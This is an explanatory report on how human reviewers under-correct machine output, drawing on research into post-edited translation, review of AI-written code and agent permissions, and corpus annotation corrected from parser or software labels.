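| Word variety | 1.3–2.1% lower | 1.2–4.8% lower |
| Lexical density | 1.0–4.3% lower | 0.5–3.5% lower |
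| Length ratio | 25–39% lower | from 10% lower to 7% higher |
| Word-class order | 8.6–13.8% lower | 2.0–6.3% lower |

Toral concludes that post-edited text is simpler, more normalised (standardised) and closer to the source language than human translation. The evidence is most consistent for word variety. The largest effects on length and word order come from Taraxü, where the comparison is least fair, because a human translator who never saw the German sentence had no reason to match its length. In the other two datasets these effects are modest, and for French the effect on the length ratio is in the opposite direction. The subtitle dataset has a different weakness, because volunteers may have produced its human translations while professionals did the post-editing.

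In the datasets where editors worked on the same machine output that Toral measured, they closed between 30% and 81% of the gap in word variety between machine and human translation. Toral calls what remained the "footprint" of the machine and attributes it to *priming*, citing a 2013 study by Green, Heer and Manning for the idea. Priming is closely related to anchoring and means that seeing one wording makes a translator more likely to use it. Instructions could produce the same result, since an editor who must keep correct text will keep the machine's choices with or without priming. Two of the three datasets used light post-editing. The third used full post-editing and had the largest loss of word variety, so minimal editing can't be the whole cause. But the texts and systems also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of priming from that of instructions.

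### How correct sentences add up to a poorer corpus

Translations can become less varied even when no one makes a mistake. In the French sentence about the exact protocol, both "exact" and "précis" are correct. Suppose that translators working from scratch would choose "exact" in 600 of 1,000 texts and "précis" in the other 400, while a machine that favours the more common word chooses "exact" in 950. Editors have no reason to object to either word. If they swap each word for the other 4% of the time as a matter of taste, the final texts contain "exact" 914 times and "précis" 86 times.

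Each of the 1,000 sentences is fine, but the chance that two texts picked at random use the same word has risen from 52% to 84%. A reviewer who checks sentences one at a time would find nothing to correct. If a client told editors not to swap words for reasons of taste, the texts would lose slightly more variety.

Translators seem to leave some of the machine's word choices unchanged even when they correct its errors. Toral reports that a 2018 study by Farrell of Wikipedia texts in Italian found that machine translation tends to use only the most frequent of the possible solutions. Post-edited texts also did this to some extent, even though they had about as many errors as human translations. The effect is hard to see in a single text. In a 2017 study by Daems and colleagues, translation students could not tell which Dutch news translations were post-edited, and neither could a classifier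 that used 55 linguistic features.

Readers often like post-edited text as much as human translation, or more. Green, Heer and Manning had crowdworkers rank translations of Wikipedia sentences into Arabic, French and German, and the post-edited versions ranked significantly higher in all three languages. In a 2015 survey of Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada, 49% preferred a post-edited version of library information and 42% preferred the human one. But in an older comparison of software manuals in German, 63% of choices favoured human translation, although the judges rated post-editing higher for accuracy and human translation higher for style. These are reasonable tests of whether a text serves its reader, but they are poor at detecting lost variety, especially when the judges see isolated sentences, because nobody can tell from one use of a word that it has become too common.

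Less variety is sometimes desirable. A technical manual should use the same term for the same part every time, and Toral accepts that diversity and consistency are in tension in translation. None of the three datasets contains technical text, however. Toral worries that heavy use of post-editing could, in the long run, leave a language with a smaller vocabulary and more constructions borrowed from the source language. This is still a conjecture, but the concern becomes more pressing if old post-edits are also used as training data.

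Newer translation systems changed the pattern without removing it. In Toral's subtitle data, edited output from neural systems was closer to the target language's natural word order than edited output from the older statistical systems, but its vocabulary was less varied. Compared with human translation into German, word variety was 4.2% lower with neural systems and 3.5% lower with statistical ones. For French, the differences were 1.9% and 0.7%. So a system that needs fewer corrections can affect vocabulary more, partly because editors have fewer occasions to rewrite a sentence.

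Large language models can rewrite a whole translation instead of patching it, and *Iterative Translation Refinement with Large Language Models* suggests this might avoid post-editese. Later evidence is less encouraging. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared humans and language models as editors of draft translations. The humans changed 52% of segments and were slightly more likely to change the more literal ones, though the correlation was only 0.03. The models rewrote 87% to 99% of human drafts but were less likely to change literal segments.

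## What do programmers let through when AI writes or reviews the code?

Programmers accept a machine's work when they take a suggestion into the file they are working on, approve a finished change that an AI wrote, or rely on an AI's comments when they review code. The defaults differ in these cases. A suggestion disappears unless the programmer accepts it. A finished change usually arrives as a *pull request*, a proposed edit to a shared codebase that colleagues can comment on before someone merges it into the main version. An AI's review comments are more like a machine translation, because in some tools they stay in the review unless the reviewer deletes them.

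### Accepting first and checking later

The acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers take, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor measure of whether they approved of the code. It did correlate with how productive programmers felt in a survey of more than 2,000 Copilot users cited in *Reading Between the Lines*.

In that study, 21 programmers worked on a short task with the August 2022 version of Copilot, then watched a recording of their screen and labelled what they were doing at each moment. They marked 61 moments when they had put off thinking about a suggestion, compared with roughly 350 acceptances in total. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted before thinking them through, but only 18% of those they had checked first, a difference that a log of acceptances doesn't show.

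Programmers often had good reason to put off checking a suggestion, because Copilot sometimes proposed a line that called a function not defined until a later suggestion. In 53% of the deferred cases, they checked the code immediately after accepting it. Counting this later work raised the average checking time for deferred suggestions from about 3 seconds to 15. Programmers also went back to 19% of the suggestions they had checked before accepting.

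The acceptance rate also depends on what the programmer is doing when the suggestion appears. Participants accepted 80% of the suggestions they were actively checking, but 11% of those that appeared while they were writing instructions for Copilot and 7% of those that appeared while they were writing new code. Programmers probably rejected many suggestions only because they were in the way. A company could therefore raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions at bad moments, without improving the code.

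*Reading Between the Lines* recommends counting the accepted suggestions that are still in the code after, say, ten minutes. This is better than counting every acceptance because programmers have had time to check. But code they kept is still a machine label left unchanged, and the count includes errors that nobody noticed. A company that trains its next model on this code will train it on those errors too. The study is also small and describes a tool that proposed a few lines at a time. AI agents now write whole changes, so more depends on the review afterwards.

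### Starting from an AI's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how AI help affects code reviewers. They planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to plain bugs, in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. Then 29 developers wrote 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started from nothing, a third from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), and a third from a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatic. Reviewers could keep, edit or delete the comments they were given.

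| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

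ChatGPT's reviews made the final reviews longer but did not help people find more of the planted issues. Reviewers found 50% of the issues with or without ChatGPT's reviews, which mentioned 42% on average. If ChatGPT's finds had been independent of the reviewers' own, the two together should have covered about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). So either ChatGPT mostly found easy issues that the reviewers would have found anyway, or the reviewers searched less themselves.

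Tufano and colleagues think the reviewers searched less, and some of their results support this. Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review added 4.7 issues of their own, not counting the comments they kept, compared with 7.7 for those who started from nothing. Some of the difference must be overlap, since nobody needs to report an issue that is already on the list. Reviewers in all three groups also commented on a similar number of lines each, but those with an AI review chose more of the same lines as one another. The study did not track eye movements, so it can't show where they looked. Still, a team that asks three people to review a change presumably hopes they will notice different things, and this may happen less if all three start from the same AI review.

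The sample is too small to show whether ChatGPT's reviews helped or harmed. In the regression, their estimated effect on the odds of finding a planted issue is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from halving those odds to doubling them. The differences in time were not statistically significant either. Reviewers' confidence was about the same in all three groups, at 3.5 to 3.8 out of 5.

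Many of ChatGPT's comments were valid, so reviewers were not necessarily wrong to keep most of them, but they were less important. Two outside developers rated the issues from 1 (minor) to 3 (serious). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's extra issues averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's comments described a method's logic as sound and suggested adding explanations. ChatGPT also missed a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16, and a reviewer who assumed its list was complete would miss that error too.

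GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones would probably find more. The third group's behavior suggests how reviewers would use a much better tool. These reviewers kept all the correct comments, and took no less time than the others because they still checked each one. But they had no reason to distrust any comment, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have caught a confidently stated mistake in an otherwise excellent review.

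### Can a comment make reviewers stricter?

Comments can also draw attention to errors that reviewers would otherwise ignore. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) had 85 developers each review one of two Java changes. Each change contained two bugs of one type and one bug of another. About half of the developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type.

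In the first change, the comment was about a missing check for an empty ("null") input. Of the 21 developers who saw it, 13 found the second bug of this type, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not see it. Developers in the second group explained that they had concentrated on the logic, or that they normally assume whoever calls the function will supply a proper value. The comment therefore seems to have done more than direct attention. It probably also changed the correction standard of some developers who saw it, at least for the rest of the review, so that they began to treat as a bug something they would usually leave to another programmer.

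The comment may also have distracted them. Fourteen of the 21 developers who saw it (67%) found the unrelated bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who didn't see it (82%). The difference could easily be chance, and Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments are helpful reminders, but with so few people the experiment can't rule out a substantial distraction. In the second change, where the comment pointed out a type of bug that reviewers usually look for anyway, it made no clear difference to how often developers found either type of bug.

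The two experiments lead to opposite advice. Spadini and colleagues defend the usual practice of letting reviewers see one another's comments, while Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code before reading the AI's review. Both could be right, since a single accurate comment about a neglected type of bug is very different from a list of nine issues that looks like a finished review. Reading the AI's review second seems safer, because the reviewer can still use its reminders without having started from its list.

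Developers may prefer to see the AI's comments before they review the code themselves. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, built two versions of a review assistant for the Swedish company WirelessCar. One gave a summary and possible concerns at the start. The other answered only when asked, partly to avoid steering reviewers as the AI had in Tufano's experiment. Ten developers tried both and generally preferred the first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, where a reviewer is also least equipped to notice what the AI left out. The study recorded developers' preferences but did not count the bugs they missed.

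### Reading code with an AI label

Reviewers may treat code differently if they think an AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. In two of the files, a notice said that a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI had generated certain passages, and gave the prompt. In fact, people had written all the code, which came from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT. The researchers rotated the notices so that some participants saw a passage with a notice and others saw it without one.

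Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer. The difference was negligible for very short code, but was about 5 seconds (33%) for one six-line passage and 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line one. The distance their eyes jumped between fixations did not change. Researchers often use this distance to tell careful reading from skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time without being more thorough.

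That conclusion depends heavily on one measure. Someone who reads at the same pace across the page but stops longer at each point may well be thinking harder. The notice also gave reviewers the prompt to check, and 14 of them used it to understand the code or to see whether the code did what the programmer had asked for. Some of the added time may therefore come from using the prompt rather than from suspicion of AI.

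The researchers planted faults in the files and told participants that nobody would assess their performance. They did not score whether participants found the faults, so the study does not show whether the extra time led to fewer missed errors.

The interviews suggest the label affected what some people counted as a likely error. Twelve participants said they used different criteria for labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistency, because they expected its logic to be sound. Those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A game developer said strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason behind it, while the same code from an AI looks wrong. The remaining 20 said they reviewed everything the same way, though they too tended to give the labelled passages a little extra attention.

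This extra caution may depend on the label being rare. If nearly every change in a codebase carries the label, it no longer helps reviewers decide where to spend their time.

### Twice as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and the average active developer was opening 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

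AI may have caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and could have come from better models or something else. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

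Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, and the company filled much of the gap with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

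The percentages understate how much more code now goes in without human review, because the number of pull requests also grew. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By the end of the period, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before.

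Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't give an undercorrection rate. They also don't show that reviewers became more lenient towards AI code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI work were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments after the mandate and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. This fits the longer reading times in the eye-tracking study, though the company chose which changes to label and the AI ones may have been harder.

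Other codebases show a wider gap between AI and human work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate for those with AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI pull requests and to 46% for the rest, though some of the rest probably contained AI code that the detection methods missed. Larger changes would also lower comments per line, even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before.

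In open-source projects more generally, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests combining human and AI work closed without an explicit review. About two thirds came from people who did not own the code they changed. Their contributions went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. This pattern was reversed for purely human work. Non-owners may have used AI for simpler tasks, which would justify some of the difference.

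### What a revert rate can reveal

Despite the thinner human review, He and colleagues found no rise in *reverts*, pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and their share of a developer's own pull requests did not rise after the developer adopted AI. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since someone would probably have undone more of the new code if it had regularly broken the product.

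It is much weaker evidence about errors that are harder to see. A revert happens only if a change has a fault, someone notices, and that person decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. As a rough formula,

revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults that people undo.

Suppose 4% of changes have a fault, people notice half of the faults, and they revert half of the changes where they notice one. The revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% while people notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes with an unnoticed fault rises from 2% to 6%. People will notice crashes and failed payments however little they read the code, but a security hole or a rarely used function that returns the wrong number could remain for years.

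If an AI can repair a fault in minutes, programmers have less reason to undo the whole change. The study estimates that, for usage in April 2026, pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6 times per developer at the company, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The data don't show whether the extra fixes repaired new AI code or old defects that nobody previously had time for. Over the next one or two weeks, developers were no more likely to follow an AI change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison did not check whether the fix touched the same files.

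The paper also found that AI-labelled pull requests were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. This means that people less often labelled reverts as AI work, not that they were less likely to undo the AI's changes.

### Letting an agent run

Programmers have to decide what to accept from a coding agent before there is a finished change to review, because the agent asks permission to edit files and run commands as it works. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long required users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. In early 2026, Anthropic published data on how users' approval habits change with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain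 News, the figure was over 40% by the time users reached 750 sessions, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

In text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic describes the change as "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that part of it may come from users adjusting the default to suit their preferences. People who dislike working this way may also give up before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody changed their habits.

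The rise in interruptions also has more than one possible explanation. A user who approves each step can redirect the agent by refusing permission. With automatic approval, the same user has to interrupt, so some of the increase may be objections that would otherwise have been refusals. And if experienced users give the agent longer tasks, each turn contains more work. If their turns were twice as long, interrupting 9% of them would be a lower rate per action than interrupting 5% of the shorter turns.

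Approving every step may never have been a very strong check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that manual review can become a habit. That figure alone does not show that users had stopped checking, since most requests may be harmless. Automatic mode, which interrupts users less often, is now the default on several plans. Anthropic says it did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested, but Anthropic sells the product, and the evidence concerns permission to act rather than the quality of the code.

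### Lower standards, or a different kind of checking?

Programmers who approve more and comment less may have lowered their standards. They may also have moved from checking each step to monitoring the overall work, as managers do with people they have learned to trust.

A third explanation, that reviewers kept the same idea of good code but had no more time for careful reviews and approved the rest without them, fits the review data better than a general lowering of standards. At the company, the load per reviewer doubled while the number of reviews with comments stayed level for the typical reviewer, which is roughly what would happen in that case. People also spent more time on AI code when they did review it, both in the eye-tracking study and in the company's own records. That would be unlikely if programmers had stopped caring about what the AI wrote.

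There is some evidence that programmers are moving towards overseeing the work as a whole instead of checking each step. Experienced Claude Code users still intervene, and the Copilot users often returned to code they had accepted without much thought. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers who believed that a machine had written a change shifted their gaze from the code to its tests. This can be an efficient way to work, since someone who approves forty harmless commands one at a time may be too bored to notice that the agent misunderstood the task at the start.

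But reading code and checking its results catch different errors. One issue that Tufano and colleagues planted was a Java method that built up text unnecessarily slowly. The method returned the right text, so a person who watched the agent work and saw the tests pass would have had no reason to object. Most of the planted issues were of this general kind, because the researchers followed an earlier finding that 77% of the issues reviewers identify concern how easy the code is to understand and change, and 23% concern what it does. If programmers stop reading the code and judge it by its results, they could keep a high standard for what it does and still let most of the other issues through.

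## How does data corrected from machine labels differ from data labelled from scratch?

Researchers can study how machine labels affect the final data by having some people label a text from scratch while others correct a machine's labels for the same text. Much of this work concerns grammar, where written guidelines settle most questions and errors are fairly easy to define.

### Correcting grammatical tags

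The Penn Treebank is a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English in which every word has a tag for its grammatical category, such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb". A program proposed the tags and people corrected them. The team compared this method with tagging by hand in a small experiment, which Marcus, Santorini and Magerman (1990) report in *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English*. Four annotators tagged four texts by hand and then corrected the program's tags in four others. Each text had about 2,000 words. In 1993, Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz gave these averages:

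| | Tagging by hand | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Time per 1,000 words | 44 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Words on which two annotators disagreed | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Words that differed from a benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The time saving is large enough to be convincing. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because every annotator tagged by hand first and so had more practice when they started correcting machine labels.

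The corrected texts may also have been easier. The program's tags differed from the benchmark on 9.6% of words in the texts that people tagged by hand, but on only 7.8% in the texts they corrected. If human errors had fallen in the same proportion, the 5.4% error rate for tagging by hand would have been about 4.4%, and correcting would have had the lower error rate by 0.4 points instead of 1.4. But one of the corrected texts was full of a symbol that the guidelines didn't cover. Without it, the error rate for correcting drops to between 3.0% and 3.4%.

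The benchmark is another weak point. The team made it by adapting and correcting the tags of an older collection, the Brown Corpus. The program had learned from the same corpus, so a program tag that an annotator left unchanged may have been more likely to match the benchmark. Overall, correcting machine tags probably didn't reduce accuracy here and may have improved it.

Fort and Sagot (2010) later re-annotated parts of the Penn Treebank, both from scratch and by correcting several kinds of machine labels. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* confirms the gain in quality and adds that even a fairly inaccurate tagger saves time. Fort and Sagot also found biases in the corrected data and warned users to take them into account.

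### Two parsers and three sets of labels

After the Penn Treebank, projects for German, French, Arabic and other languages also started from automatic output. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested whether labels corrected from a program's output are biased towards that program.

The study used two *parsers*, Turbo and RBG. A parser works out which word each word in a sentence depends on (its "head") and how the two are related. Students checked the parsers' output and each word's grammatical category. In one example, the machine labels "help" in "you need help" as a verb, and a reviewer changes it to a noun that is the object of "need".

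The 360 sentences came from essays by learners of English. Five trained MIT students did all the work, and the researchers randomly assigned their jobs for each sentence. One student labelled the sentence from scratch, and another corrected those labels. A third corrected the machine labels from Turbo, and a fourth corrected those from RBG. The fifth acted as a judge. None of the students knew where the labels they were checking had come from.

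This produced three sets of labels for the same sentences. Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against each set using the *labelled attachment score* (LAS), the percentage of words to which a parser gives both the right head and the right relation.

| Labels used as the answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, corrected by a person | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's labels, corrected by a person | 89.2 | 84.9 |
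| RBG's labels, corrected by a person | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers perform equally well on data that people labelled from scratch. On data corrected from its own output, each parser beats the other, by an average of 3.9 points. Anyone choosing a parser based on one of the corrected sets would therefore pick the one that supplied the initial labels. Differences between the students or the sentences are unlikely to explain this, because the sentences were the same and the students' tasks were assigned at random.

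Turbo's labels differed from the human-made ones on 17.7% of words, but the students who checked Turbo's labels changed only 10.8% of them. They must have left at least 39% of the differences in place. For RBG, the figure is at least 32%. These percentages are not exact undercorrection rates, because the human-made labels were sometimes wrong or no better than the parser's.

The students had to approve or correct every word's labels, so they could not accept any by default. The file had a "#" beside each word, and they either removed it to approve the labels or wrote a correction after it. Berzak and colleagues added this step so that nobody would overlook a label. The parsers still influenced the students, even though the students were experienced and had each already labelled about 800 sentences.

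Each parser also scored about 2.5 points higher on data corrected from the *other* parser's output than on the human-made data. Both were trained on the same collection of web English, so they presumably shared some tendencies. This part of the increase is harder to interpret than the 3.9-point gap, because two parsers that agree may both be right. Some of the 2.5 points may reflect human errors that a reviewer of parser output avoided.

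The judges' choices help distinguish between these possibilities. Wherever the sets differed, the judge ranked the competing labels without knowing their source. Overall, judges preferred the human-made label in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the kind of label. The table breaks down the cases in which a reviewer had approved a parser's label that differed from the human-made one.

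| Who proposed the approved label | Category | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Turbo | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| Only RBG | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Both parsers | 52% | 58% | 52% |

*Share of cases in which the judge preferred the human-made label*

Judges usually thought the reviewer should not have approved a label that only one parser had proposed. They had little preference when both parsers had proposed the label, except for a modest one on heads. So the bias towards a single parser mostly led to worse labels being accepted, while the bias towards labels both parsers proposed did much less harm.

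Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch. This would keep much of the time saving but would not remove the 2.5-point increase. It also relies on the parsers making different mistakes. Parsers trained on the same data in the same way could agree on a wrong label, which would then go to a reviewer inclined to approve it.

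### Why did a Czech study find no loss of quality?

In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison before labelling two million words of Czech and reached a much more favourable conclusion. Four annotators worked on eight texts of 1,250 words each. For every text, two corrected a parser's output while the other two labelled from scratch, and the pairs swapped roles after each text. Swapping roles avoids the main problem with the Penn experiment, where correcting always came second.

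When annotators had no other aids, those who corrected the parser's output scored 95.0 LAS and those who started from scratch scored 94.5. Across the whole experiment, working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average. Annotators who corrected parser output also agreed with each other slightly more. Mikulová and colleagues conclude that correction saves time and makes the data more consistent without reducing its quality.

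The half-point difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error. A loss of about one point is also possible, but a large loss looks unlikely. Other aids mattered more than the starting point. When annotators also had automatic rule checks and could see a separate analysis of the sentence's meaning, scores rose to 96.6 for those who corrected and 96.8 for those who started from scratch.

The results differ partly because the machine labels differed in quality. The Czech parser had scored about 91 on similar text, though it did somewhat worse in the experiment because some of the rules had changed. The English parsers scored 82 on the learners' essays, which contained grammatical errors and were unlike the text the parsers were trained on.

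The studies also compared correction with different alternatives. The Czech study compared one person's corrections with one person's labels from scratch. For English, one person had written the human-made labels and another had checked them, so the parser-based labels were compared against a higher standard.

A small extension of the earlier worked example shows how these two factors interact. If θ is the machine's accuracy, α the undercorrection rate and 1 − s the overcorrection rate, then corrected data contain fewer errors than data labelled from scratch when

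α(1 − θ) + (1 − s)θ < e,

where e is the error rate of people who start from scratch. With the earlier rates of 30% and 2%, and a machine that is right 90% of the time, the left-hand side is 4.8%. That beats a single annotator who makes 5.5% errors, as the Czech annotators did without aids. It would lose to two people who together make 3%. If the machine is right only 82% of the time and the reviewers' rates stay the same, the left-hand side rises to 7.0%, and correction loses in both cases.

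Reviewers' rates may not stay the same. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff compared three ways of generating machine labels for an Alsatian dialect and found that annotators adapted their effort to how good the labels seemed. If people check poor labels more carefully, they will make up for some of the machine's errors, but the English results suggest they won't make up for all of them.

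The studies also used different methods to determine which labels were correct. In the Czech study, the people who wrote the guidelines settled every difference among the four annotations of a text. Two of the four had started from scratch, so a parser error could go unnoticed only if both of those annotators had made the same mistake. That seems a fair test, although seeing two people agree on the parser's answer might have influenced the final decision. In the English study, the judges had trained and worked alongside the annotators, which may have made them more sympathetic to the human-made labels.

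The Czech comparison measured how many errors were in the data, not whether they resembled the parser's. This resemblance matters because two equally accurate sets of labels can still give very different results when someone uses them to test the parser.

- *From scratch:* People make 50 errors, spread evenly over the text, and never make the same error as the parser. About 45 of them fall on words that the parser had right. The parser matches 855 labels and scores 85.5%.
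- *By correction:* People fix 50 of the parser's 100 errors, leave the other 50 and add none. The parser matches 950 labels and scores 95%.

Both sets are 95% accurate, and the parser's true accuracy is 90% in both cases. The example is extreme, because people and parsers tend to find the same words difficult, but it shows that the Czech and English results could both be right. A team that needs Czech sentences for studying grammar can reasonably use the faster method, but a team comparing parsers should worry about that method even if its labels are just as accurate.

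### Labels that nobody adds

Every word has a grammatical category, so an annotator who works through a sentence will come to each word. In other tasks, annotators must also decide what to label, and machine labels can affect which parts of the text they look at.

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), Levy, Agrawal and colleagues asked 18 clinicians, most of them in their third or fourth year of medical school, to mark every medical concept in hospital notes and link each one to an entry in a medical vocabulary of more than 400,000. The notes are hard to read. For example, in "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC", "carbo" means the drug carboplatin and "TNBC" means triple-negative breast cancer.

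In the first stage, the clinicians chose which phrases to mark, and most of them then saw a list of ten suggested entries for each phrase. They learned quite well when to trust the list, searching further only 17% of the time when it contained the right entry and more than 80% of the time when it contained no suitable one.

For one group, the researchers removed the right entry from some lists that would normally have included it. These clinicians searched further in 73% of such cases, but found and correctly labelled only 53% of the concepts, compared with 76% for the others. Some chose a related entry instead, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. They seem to have learned which kinds of phrase the machine usually handled well, and so were unprepared when it unexpectedly failed.

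In the second stage, most of the clinicians received notes in which the software had already marked phrases and filled in labels. They could accept, change or delete each label. The median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong labels, compared with an undercorrection rate of roughly one-third for the baseline group in the emissions experiment. Individual rates ranged from 8% to 58%, and clinicians' accuracy in the first stage did not predict how they did in the second. Ten clinicians accepted "persistence", a term for mental perseverance, as the label for a persistent cough.

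The clinicians were also less likely to add labels of their own when they were given pre-filled ones. Of the concepts the software had not marked, clinicians with pre-filled labels found a median of 58%, while those without them found 74%. For compound terms such as "decompensated CHF" (a worsening of heart failure), the figures were 31% and 64%. Only three clinicians worked without pre-filled labels, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own. But the same clinicians had all done the first stage without pre-filled labels, and all but one of those who later received them found a smaller share of such concepts than before.

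None of them seems to have noticed. In the exit survey, everyone said pre-filled labels made it easier to mark the rest. One clinician reported double-checking for parts without labels, but found 37% of those concepts, down from 63%.

Clinicians with pre-filled labels missed fewer concepts overall than those who worked unaided. The software marked 76% of the concepts in the notes. Clinicians accepted over 99% of its suggestions when these were entirely correct, while the unaided group found only 89% of the same concepts.

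| | Without pre-filled labels | With pre-filled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 760 that the software marked | 84 | 8 |
| Missed, of the 240 that it did not mark | 62 | 101 |
| Total missed | 146 | 109 |

With pre-filled labels, the total number of missing concepts falls by a quarter, which may be all that matters to someone who wants a fuller record of a patient's illnesses. But about 93% of the concepts still missing are ones that the software also missed, compared with about 43% without pre-filled labels. The finished data would contain almost everything the software could already find, and would be weakest on the rare and compound terms for which human labelling was most needed.

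Omissions are harder to notice than wrong labels because a reviewer has nothing to look at. A wrong label appears on the screen next to the words it describes, and in this tool the clinician had to click to accept it. To find a missing label, a clinician must read the unmarked text as if the software had not already checked it, and the workflow has no step to confirm that anyone has done so. Leaving a phrase unmarked is in effect also a machine label, but it becomes final without a click.

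The usual checks also fail to detect omissions. When a team samples finished labels to count errors, the sample includes only labels that exist. An edit log records the suggestions people rejected, but not the phrases nobody considered. If two annotators start from the same pre-filled notes and both skip a phrase, they will appear to agree that it needed no label. To detect these omissions, someone has to label at least some of the notes without seeing the software's work.

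### Tasks with several defensible answers

Many labelling tasks, such as deciding which themes come up in a conversation, don't have the best answer that grammar guidelines and medical vocabularies usually provide. A reviewer may leave the machine's label in place because it is one of several they could defend, even if they would have chosen another themselves. The corrected data can therefore differ a good deal from data labelled from scratch without anyone making a mistake, as with "exact" and "précis" in translation.

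The experiment with conversations about health and vaccines in New York was of this kind. GPT-4 seemed to do much better in it once annotators had seen its suggestions. Five crowdworkers labelled each of the 200 quotes with any of 20 themes that applied, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had given. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. These figures come from the preprint by Schroeder and colleagues, which lists 410 annotators across the whole study. The version they published in July 2025 lists 350.

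Majority voting probably made the effect look larger than it was for each person. Suppose each worker has a 45% chance of choosing GPT-4's label without having seen it. The chance that at least three out of five choose it is about 41%. If seeing the suggestion raises each worker's chance to 70%, the chance of a majority rises to about 84%. Teams use several annotators because their individual mistakes should cancel out, but this works only if the mistakes are independent. When everyone has seen the same suggestion, voting strengthens its influence.

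The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn from the data. Schroeder and colleagues looked at the reasons people gave for their decisions about vaccines. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motivation in the labels from unassisted workers, with 4 quotes, but it tied for second place, with 19, in the labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. A health department could draw a very different conclusion about what persuades people, even though human annotators had approved every label.

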